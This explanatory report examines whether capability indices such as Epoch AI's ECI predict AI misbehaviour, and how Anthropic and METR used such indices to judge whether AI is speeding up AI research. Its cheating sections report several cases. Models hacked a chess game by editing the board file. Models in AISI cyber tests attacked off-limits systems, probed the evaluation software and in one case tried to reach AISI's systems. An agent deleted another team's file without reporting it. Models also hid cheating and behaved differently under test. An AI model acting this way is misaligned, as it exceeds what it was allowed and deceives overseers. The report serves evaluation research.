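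The first published version, from June 2026, drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a known software weakness. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5 months. At 15 ECI points a year, seven months is roughly nine points, so an analyst who had estimated Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill in April 2026 by extending the trend would have been about nine points too low.

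On the AECI, Mythos Preview also scored far above Anthropic's other models at the time, so much of the jump in cybersecurity may have come from a rise in general capability. The domain indices can't show whether cybersecurity has improved faster than other skills over the years, because Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the ECI. They can show a sudden jump, or a developer whose models move from below average to above average in a field.

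Even the cybersecurity index covers only part of cybersecurity. Finding unknown vulnerabilities is a different skill from exploiting known ones. Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding vulnerabilities in source code, so it looked at real discoveries instead. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after selected companies got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so people were looking much harder. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already scanned, the model found one low-severity vulnerability. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting vulnerabilities, but that its advantage in finding them on a fixed budget remains unclear.

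## Does capability predict deception, cheating and other misbehaviour across model families?

Capability is whether Claude Mythos Preview can exploit a known software weakness, while propensity is how likely it is to do so on a system that its task puts off limits. Capability limits how much a model can misbehave, since a model that can't find a hidden answer file can't copy from it. Within that limit, the rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on what the developer rewarded and penalised in training.

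Developers all want high scores on capability benchmarks, but their goals for behaviour vary more. They may put different amounts of effort into preventing cheating, and they can reasonably disagree about how many borderline requests a model should refuse. Two equally capable models from different companies could therefore misbehave at very different rates.

### Reasons to expect a rise, a fall or a peak

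Misbehaviour might rise with capability because it takes skill. A model has to notice a flaw in a task or its scoring before it can cheat, and work out what a user wants to hear before it can flatter them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a test in which Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they had no chance of beating. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to hack the game in 36% of 123 runs. The later o3 hacked it in 88% of runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly.

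Misbehaviour might also fall as capability rises. A better model has less need to cheat, and it misreads fewer instructions, so it breaks fewer rules by mistake. Newer safety training could lower the rate in newer models, whatever their capability.

The two effects can combine into a peak. Suppose a model cheats only when it can find a shortcut and can't do the task honestly. Its chance of cheating is then

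w × σ(α(C − D₁)) × [1 − σ(α(C − D₂))],

where D₁ is the difficulty of finding the shortcut, D₂ is the difficulty of the honest solution, and w is the model's willingness, meaning how often it takes a shortcut in that situation. This is the same product of a rising and a falling sigmoid that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for risk aversion. With a slope of 0.2, difficulties of 140 and 160, and a willingness of 50%, it gives:

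| Capability | Finds the shortcut | Can't do the task honestly | Cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 12% | 99.8% | 6% |
| 140 | 50% | 98% | 25% |
| 150 | 88% | 88% | 39% |
| 160 | 98% | 50% | 25% |
| 170 | 99.8% | 12% | 6% |

An analyst with data only from models scoring 130 to 150 would predict that cheating will keep rising with capability, while one with data only from 150 to 170 would predict that it will keep falling. Raising both difficulties by 20 points moves the peak from 150 to 170, so a model can rarely cheat on last year's test and still cheat often on the harder work that people now give it. The chess test had no achievable honest solution, so only the rising half of the curve applied.

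Training changes willingness more directly than it changes the other parts of the formula, and the formula does not link willingness to capability. If one developer's models have a willingness of 50% and another's have 5%, the first developer's models will cheat ten times as often as the second's at any given level of capability.

### The first systematic test

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to compare a wide range of safety benchmarks with general capability. They worried that developers could engage in "safetywashing" by presenting ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Their capability score was the first principal component (PC1) of models' standardised scores on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and common sense. It explained 70.8% of the variance in those scores among 26 chat models and 78.3% among 27 base models.

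They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, after reversing some scales so that a higher score always meant safer. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse. These are some of the results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
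| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its refusals | −0.31 |
| TAP | Resists jailbreaks that another model writes | −0.43 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical play in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
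| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench were at least as closely tied to capability as a typical capability benchmark. The WMDP result is also unsurprising, because WMDP is a knowledge test with its score inverted.

Ren and colleagues suggest that the split is between knowledge and propensity. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a wrong action, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Ren and colleagues warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability, since some propensity tests may also measure capability. Ai2's BenchMIRT analysis likewise found that safety tests partly measure reasoning ability.

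A safety score can easily end up measuring capability too, as happens with one of two common measures of calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. The Brier score combines a penalty for miscalibration with a penalty of p(1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy at a given level of confidence. If one model is right 90% of the time and always states 90% confidence, and another is right 60% of the time and always states 60%, both are perfectly calibrated. But p(1 − p) is 0.09 for the first model and 0.24 for the second, so the more accurate model appears safer. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.96 for Brier scores and 0.20 for calibration error alone.

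The sycophancy result is the most relevant to risk estimates because it concerns behaviour and has a clear direction. The result was almost the same for base models, at −0.66, so the training that turns a base model into an assistant can't be the only cause. Larger base models may be better at picking up the user's opinion from the prompt and continuing with text that agrees with it.

Even this result gives only a rough prediction. Squaring −0.67 gives 0.45, so capability rank accounts for less than half of the variation in sycophancy rank. The 95% interval would run from about −0.37 to −0.84 if the 26 models were unrelated, and it is wider because they are related. The interval for human-written jailbreaks includes zero. Rank correlations also don't show how many percentage points sycophancy changes with a given gain in capability. Ren and colleagues did not test whether a trend found without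 one developer's models held for those models.

None of these benchmarks isolates lying. A statement is truthful if it matches the world and honest if it matches what the model believes, so a test of honesty has to establish the model's beliefs first. TruthfulQA does not do that, and a model can score higher on it just by learning more facts. Its strong correlation with capability is therefore weak evidence about whether more capable models deceive people less.

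### Refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm

If safety were one quantity, a single curve might link it to capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by independent researchers and AISI staff, tested whether safety is one quantity. The researchers collected answers from 192 chat models, with 1 billion to about 1 trillion parameters, to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks. Each model answered each question once, and each benchmark's own scoring method marked the answers as safe or unsafe.

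They fitted the two-parameter IRT formula separately to each benchmark, counting a safe response as a correct answer. This gave every model eight "abilities", such as refusing harmful requests. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete results.

| Factors | Variance explained | Comparative fit index |
|---|---|---|
| One | 47% | – |
| Two | 69% | 0.88 |
| Three | 77% | 0.97 |

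The researchers used 0.95 as the threshold for an acceptable comparative fit index. The single factor fitted badly on another standard measure, with an error of 0.32, where values below 0.06 count as a close fit.

The first factor, refusal strictness, included HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which contain harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated with each other at 0.89, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The second factor, truthfulness, covered TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer. The third, contextual harm, covered AdvBench and Health-ORSC.

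Refusal strictness and contextual harm overlap a good deal, with a correlation of 0.65, while truthfulness and refusal strictness correlated at only 0.01. It is clearer that a single factor is not enough than how many are needed. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they can't cleanly decide between them. The factor names are also only summaries. For example, it isn't obvious why Do-Not-Answer, a set of harmful requests, should be grouped with TruthfulQA.

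Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not compare any factor with general capability, but truthfulness and refusal strictness were uncorrelated in their results, so no capability index could have a strong straight-line relation with both. The squares of an index's correlations with two uncorrelated quantities can't add up to more than 1. An index with a correlation of 0.8 with truthfulness would account for 64% of the variation in truthfulness, and could account for at most 36% of the variation in refusal strictness.

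The truthfulness factor is the most likely to track capability, because Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between capability and TruthfulQA scores. However, the later study tested different models and marked written answers, while Ren and colleagues used multiple-choice questions.

Combining the benchmarks into one safety score can also cancel out real patterns. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18. Reversing the scale of OR-Bench-Hard, so that all three measured strictness, raised the average correlation to 0.78. An analyst who correlated the average of the original scores with capability might find no relationship, even if strictness rose or fell steadily with capability.

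Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) captures this trade-off in an index that combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of related harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. The article plots both the combined score and the refusal rate against the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models without separate safety classifiers. If the closed models are also more capable, their extra safeguards could create a correlation between safety and capability.

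Differences between developers are often large even when their models are close in capability. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists these HarmBench scores from late 2025, where 1 is safest:

| Model | HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 |

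GPT-5 scored 0.98 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.65, although they are only about five ECI points apart. On SimpleSafetyTests, an easier set of harmful requests, all six models scored between 0.92 and 1.00, so the size of the gap between developers depends on the test.

Weak models can also look safe because they don't understand an attack. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* found no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its resistance to jailbreaks, and noted that small models sometimes resisted better. Some jailbreaks hide a request in a code or a complicated role-play, and a model that can't follow these is unable to comply. If such models were included in a plot of safety against capability, safety would seem to fall as capability rose, even if only comprehension had changed.

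### Cheating on cybersecurity tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* studies behaviour closer to what a risk analyst cares about. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. The paper counts it as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or breaks a rule to reach the goal. Common ways of cheating were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer.

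Every model that AISI tested tried to cheat, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability across developers. AISI infers that training, including alignment training, shapes cheating substantially. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives rates from 475 runs per model:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
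| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |

Each of these rates could be off by about three percentage points in either direction by chance alone. The rates therefore show no measurable change across the three successive OpenAI releases. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 is probably real.

Forkast reports, however, that METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had evaluated before. METR and AISI set different tasks, so both results can be right. But for what seems to be the same behaviour, an analyst would get a flat curve from AISI's results and one that rises at the end from METR's.

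Cheating also depends on the instructions models receive. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary prompt, all but one model cheated, and 37.1% of apparent successes involved cheating. The average success rate was 41.5%, but it fell to 26.1% when only honest solutions counted. Counting cheated successes inflates the capability scores of the models that cheat most, which creates a spurious positive correlation between capability and cheating.

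The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. It cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, a fall of about 1.7 logits, whereas AISI's rates for the three OpenAI models span only 0.24 logits. But for four of the 22 models, an anti-cheating prompt increased cheating. Anyone fitting a curve of cheating against capability would therefore have to specify the instructions, and could not assume that changing them would shift every model in the same direction.

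### Gray Swan's figures

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark, one of 17 in its tracker, tests 20 models on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one task in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The published cheating rates include:

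| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | −4.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | −4.5 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | −3.2 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | −3.2 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | −2.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% | −1.8 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | −1.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 0.0 |
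| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 0.5 |

In the Claude and Gemini families, the stronger models cheat less, but they also had newer training, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to capability. Claude Opus 5.5 has a much lower rate than the earlier Opus 5, and the Gemini 4 models have much lower rates than Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Faisal, the four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs.

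Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied on cheating rate even though their available index scores differ by more than five points, which doesn't fit a simple decline in cheating as capability rises. Fable 5.2 has an ECI of 174, while Epoch AI's estimates put Opus 5.5 slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 169. The cheating measurement is too imprecise to rule out a real difference, though, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

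Among these nine models, the developer accounts for 78% of the variation in the logits. Part of that could be chance, because sorting the nine models at random into groups of the same sizes would account for 38% on average. The result still suggests that a curve without a term for the developer would leave out something important.

A dozen points can't settle whether capability matters as well. With 12 unrelated models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were −0.5, only about 40% of samples would reach that threshold. Models from the same company are related, so these figures overstate what the sample can show. A set this small can reveal a tenfold difference between developers, but it would easily miss a moderate effect of capability.

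Cheating isn't a proxy for other risks either. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The ranking of developers therefore differs between hazards, even though each model's capability is the same in both tests.

### How pooling can hide a trend

"No clear trend across developers" does not imply that there is no trend within each of them. In this invented example, two developers' models improve in the same way but start from different levels:

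| Index score | Developer A's cheating rate | Developer B's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 4% | – |
| 150 | 2% | 20% |
| 160 | 1% | 10% |
| 170 | – | 5% |

Within each developer's models, the cheating rate halves with every ten points of capability. But a single line fitted to the logits of all six models is almost flat, because B's models are more capable and also more prone to cheating at the same capability. An analyst who relied on that line would conclude that capability hardly matters.

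A line fitted only to A's models makes the opposite error. Its slope is right, but it predicts a rate of 0.5% for B's strongest model, a tenth of the true 5%. Testing one of B's models would reveal most of the gap. None of these studies of misbehaviour reports a held-out family test, which would expose the problem. The evidence is therefore compatible with clear trends inside some families, with different trends in different families, and with no effect of capability at all.

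### When stronger models recognise the test

All these rates come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises one. Suppose a model cheats on 10% of the tasks it takes for real work and 2% of those it takes for tests. If it recognises 20% of tests, its measured rate is 8.4%. If its successor has the same two cheating rates but recognises 80% of tests, the measured rate falls to 3.6%. So if recognition improves with capability, measured misbehaviour will fall as capability rises, even if behaviour in real work stays the same.

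Models do not yet reliably recognise what a test measures. In an Apollo Research test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted. Forkast reports that it was completely wrong about what the test measured in about 70% of those samples. A more capable model might guess right more often.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much such a change in behaviour could distort a safety score. They told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the models followed this instruction on every question, their estimated tendency to refuse rose by a median of 1.69 logits. On a question with a slope of 1, that would raise the chance of refusal from 50% to 84%.

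Two checks together detected 94% to 97% of the runs in which a prompt had made the model more cautious. The first looks for an improbable pattern of answers, such as refusing requests that most models answer while complying with ones that most models refuse. This pattern appears when a model is cautious only on some kinds of request. A model that is cautious on everything produces a normal pattern, so the second check compares its score with earlier measurements. The experiments don't show whether the checks would work on a model trained to evade them.

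Cheating can also go unnoticed. AISI used another language model to search the records for cheating and treats its figures as lower bounds. When AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. If more capable models hide cheating more effectively, detected rates will understate their true rates by more. A detected rate of 9% could mean a true rate of 10% if nine in ten cases are caught, or 18% if half are.

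### The best-aligned model and the riskiest

A lower rate of misbehaviour would not necessarily mean lower risk, because risk also depends on what happens when a model does misbehave. In April 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, which is about how often it misbehaves, but also as probably its riskiest.

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 0.1% of tasks and people give it 10,000 tasks, resulting in ten incidents. A new model misbehaves in only 0.02% of tasks, but people trust it with 50,000, so there are still ten incidents. If the new model has access to more important systems and can do more with that access, each incident might cause five times as much harm. Total harm would then be five times as large, even though the rate of misbehaviour is five times lower.

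AISI similarly argues that even if models cheat at a constant rate, the consequences could grow, because more capable models may find methods that are more damaging and harder to detect. In one of its own tests, a faulty set-up made the task impossible, and the model was so persistent that it ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt failed because those systems were secure, but AISI says it could otherwise have succeeded.

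A model can also behave well on average and still fail occasionally. If it completes 1,000 independent test runs without an incident, its true incident rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, which would mean about 150 incidents over 50,000 tasks.

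## How do AI developers and evaluators use capability indices in risk assessment today?

In its formal risk assessments, Anthropic uses a capability index to measure how fast its models are improving, not how often they misbehave. It is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further. If such a loop had begun, the line of index values over time should bend upwards.

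### Two years of progress in one

The relevant threshold comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic also counts the threshold as crossed if AI-run research dramatically speeds up AI progress, for instance by doubling its pace (roughly two years of progress in one).

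Only the speedup from AI itself counts, because a company can also progress faster by hiring more people or buying more chips, and neither starts a feedback loop. Anthropic thinks each researcher's output would have to rise far more than twofold to double the pace of progress, because it expects diminishing returns to research effort.

Anthropic used to rely on a set of automated research tasks. A model that failed them lacked skills it would probably need to speed up research. Recent models beat the human standard on nearly all of these tasks, so the tasks can no longer show that a model lacks those skills. Anthropic now uses the index for part of this assessment, reasoning that if overall progress has not sped up, AI can't have sped it up. But if research would otherwise have slowed down, for example because the easy ideas had run out, growing help from AI could keep the index rising at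 the same rate.

### Comparing two slopes

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) applies Epoch AI's formula to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and tests connect the two sets of data, so Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values with public ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Claude Mythos 5.1 has an AECI of 162, and Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.1 a public ECI of 164, but these similar values come from different sets of benchmarks.

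To measure a change of pace, Anthropic takes each model's highest AECI across its reasoning settings and drops any model that did not set a new record. It then picks a breakpoint, fits one straight line to the values before it and another to the values after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A slope ratio of 1 means a steady pace, and 2 means a doubling. Anthropic tried three breakpoints for Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. These are the two extremes:

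| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio depends on a single step, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview two months later. An error of one AECI point in that step would change the later slope by about six points a year and the ratio by about 0.4. An error of four points would change the ratio by 1.5. Four points is roughly half the width of the interval Anthropic later published for Claude Mythos 5.

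Uneven spacing on the index would distort this ratio, just as it would distort a risk curve. If the fit stretched the upper part of the scale by 50%, a steady pace would produce a ratio of 1.5.

Anthropic estimated error bars for the AECI by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The refits share most of their benchmarks, so they probably agree more closely than fits to new benchmarks would. If the index were a simple average, its values across the 80% samples would spread only half as widely as its values across new sets of benchmarks as large as the original.

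Anthropic also tested the upward bend by removing whole families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend at release. The bend remained, but its size varied significantly with the data and the method.

Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks. Another reasonable choice could strengthen or weaken Mythos Preview's lead, and most of the benchmarks were too easy to measure the model's capability precisely. Anthropic used the capability benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a choice.

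### Why Anthropic did not attribute the bend to AI

Anthropic gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled its pace. The most direct is that people made the advances behind the jump. Anthropic interviewed the researchers involved, who had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Outsiders can't check this because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic says it gave external reviewers more information, but it calls this the evidence it can least support in public.

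Anyone can check the argument from timing. The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects work done before that model existed, so any help from AI came from its predecessors. The slope therefore can't confirm or rule out that Mythos Preview accelerates research. Only its successors' scores can provide that evidence.

Another reason is that, by Anthropic's calculation, the productivity gain from Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress. Its technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain about ten times larger.

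An outsider can check only the arithmetic. Suppose progress rises as U^ε, where U is the gain in productivity and ε is the elasticity, which measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. If a 40-fold gain is needed to double progress, ε is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain multiplies progress by 1.3. If ε were 0.4, a fourfold gain would multiply progress by 1.7, and a gain of less than sixfold would double it. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on ε, which is hard to measure.

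The fourfold figure is unclear. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research questions what "productivity" means here and how far the figure represents the company's own view. Read literally, the figure would mean that AI is worth as much to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour. Kwa (2026) instead started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic assumptions, and if the code was of similar quality, Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree, and the estimate concerns researchers' output, not the pace of progress.

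Anthropic's remaining reason is that when it investigated early reports of major discoveries by Mythos Preview, the discoveries turned out to be smaller than reported. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Outsiders can't check these cases either, and Anthropic notes that it followed up only on the positive claims, which may bias its findings.

Anthropic based the decision mostly on its daily experience with the model rather than on the index. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the surrounding software. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but it was less confident in this conclusion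 than it had been for any earlier model.

### The models that followed

Anthropic still compares new models with the trend line that preceded Mythos Preview. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 places Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above it. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

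The result for Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks when the company announced Opus 4.7.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also on the old trend, but later models were above it:

| Model | AECI | 95% interval | Benchmarks used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | 67 |
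| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 161.98 | 158.20 to 169.00 | 46 |

Opus 5 was the first model of its class to score above the line. Anthropic did not interpret this as another change of pace, because Opus 5 was statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5. It also excluded Opus 5 from the slope ratio on the grounds that the model did not advance the frontier, although its estimate was nominally the highest so far. Under the rule Anthropic had described for Mythos Preview, a new record would normally count. Including Opus 5 would probably have flattened the later line, because it barely beat its predecessor. The effect may be small, but a ratio based on so few models leaves a lot of room for judgement.

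Mythos 5.1 was also above the old trend line, but Anthropic placed it on roughly the same trend as the models since Mythos Preview and saw no further acceleration. Its index value is slightly lower than the one published for Opus 5. This doesn't mean it is less capable, because Anthropic refits the whole scale each time, as Epoch AI does, and the two models' intervals overlap almost completely.

The interval for Mythos 5.1 is 10.8 points wide, which is more than nine months of progress at the old pace. Half a year of progress would add 6.8 points at the old pace and 13.6 at double that pace. The 6.8-point difference is smaller than the interval, so one new model is rarely enough to tell whether the pace has doubled. Comparisons between models in the same fit are somewhat more precise than the interval suggests, because some errors affect all the models alike.

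### An outside check

Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports that cover all its models together. METR (2026) reviewed the February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the staff survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

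The August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July 2026. It again rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, partly because of early signs of possible acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which METR was allowed to read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

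METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR also repeated the slope calculation with the AECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these results for growth since October 2025, relative to growth from March 2024 to October 2025:

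| Calculation | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. From the index and other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) omitted the restriction to well-specified tasks when it reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Progress on vaguer work, such as choosing which research question to pursue, may have been slower.

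The slope ratio doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes, so METR judged that separately. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its old level. The same calculation gives 1.4 at the lower end of the interval and 2.4 at the upper end. Anthropic's example of a dramatic acceleration, a doubling, falls inside that range, so the company can't determine from the index whether it has crossed the threshold.

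METR based its conclusions on interviews and internal data as well as the index, but readers can't retrace most of its reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose where they depended on redacted material.

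Four days after METR's assessment appeared, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 and again decided that its model had not crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 and found it substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. That judgment addresses whether the model could replace researchers, but not whether the pace has doubled. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to Anthropic's decision because of METR's estimate, and argues that the company still makes such decisions on overall impressions after gathering its data.

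### Speed of progress and rate of harm

Success at detecting acceleration with a capability index is no evidence that the index can predict how often a model will cause harm. Calculating a slope ratio to detect acceleration requires only index values and release dates, which can come from a single developer's models. Predicting harm also requires measured rates of harm, and a relationship between those rates and the index that holds for the new model.

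Errors in the scores also affect the two uses differently. If all of a developer's models scored three points too high, the developer's slope ratio would stay the same. But an analyst who used those scores to estimate the models' cheating rates from a curve fitted to other developers' models would read every rate at the wrong point on the curve.

Anthropic doesn't use the AECI to predict misbehaviour. In its assessment of Opus 5, it rated the risk from misaligned actions as very low, based on alignment tests, monitoring and measures of how well the model could hide what it was doing. It used general capability only to compare Opus 5 with Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 was no more capable and seemed no worse aligned, so Anthropic saw no reason to raise its estimate of the risk. This argument doesn't require a curve relating capability to risk, but it doesn't work for a model more capable than any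 Anthropic has already assessed.

The risk models of Murray and colleagues estimate rates and probabilities of harm, but they start from individual benchmark tasks and expert judgement instead of a general index. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index is closer to a particular hazard, but it can't be used to estimate how many more attacks would succeed when a model moves ahead of the trend, because that also depends on the targets and their defences.

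## How would one anchor a risk estimate to the index, and when does that fail?

An analyst can tie a misbehaviour rate to an index by fitting a line to the index scores and misbehaviour rates of models already tested, then reading off the rate at a new model's score. Most of the work goes into estimating how far the new model's actual rate is likely to be from the line.

### From a behaviour to a fitted line

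The analyst first defines a behaviour narrowly enough that two people would count it the same way, such as reporting that a test passed when the agent never ran it, on a fixed set of coding tasks with a given prompt, toolset and reasoning setting. "Deception" is too vague. The analyst also has to decide which rate to estimate. NIST's *New Report*, which announced the US standards agency's February 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. A misbehaviour rate can likewise describe only the scenarios tested or the wider population of similar scenarios. A risk estimate needs the wider rate, which is less certain because the test scenarios are only a sample.

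Next come the data: incidents, runs and an index value for every model, with all the index values taken from the same fit. The basic line is

logit(rate) = a + b × index.

To keep the logits finite for models with no incidents, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, replace k incidents in n runs with (k + 0.5)/(n + 1). Under this correction, 0 in 50 becomes 0.98% and 0 in 500 becomes 0.10%, so a model can look ten times worse only because it had fewer tests. It is safer to fit the counts themselves, treating each run as a draw with probability p, where

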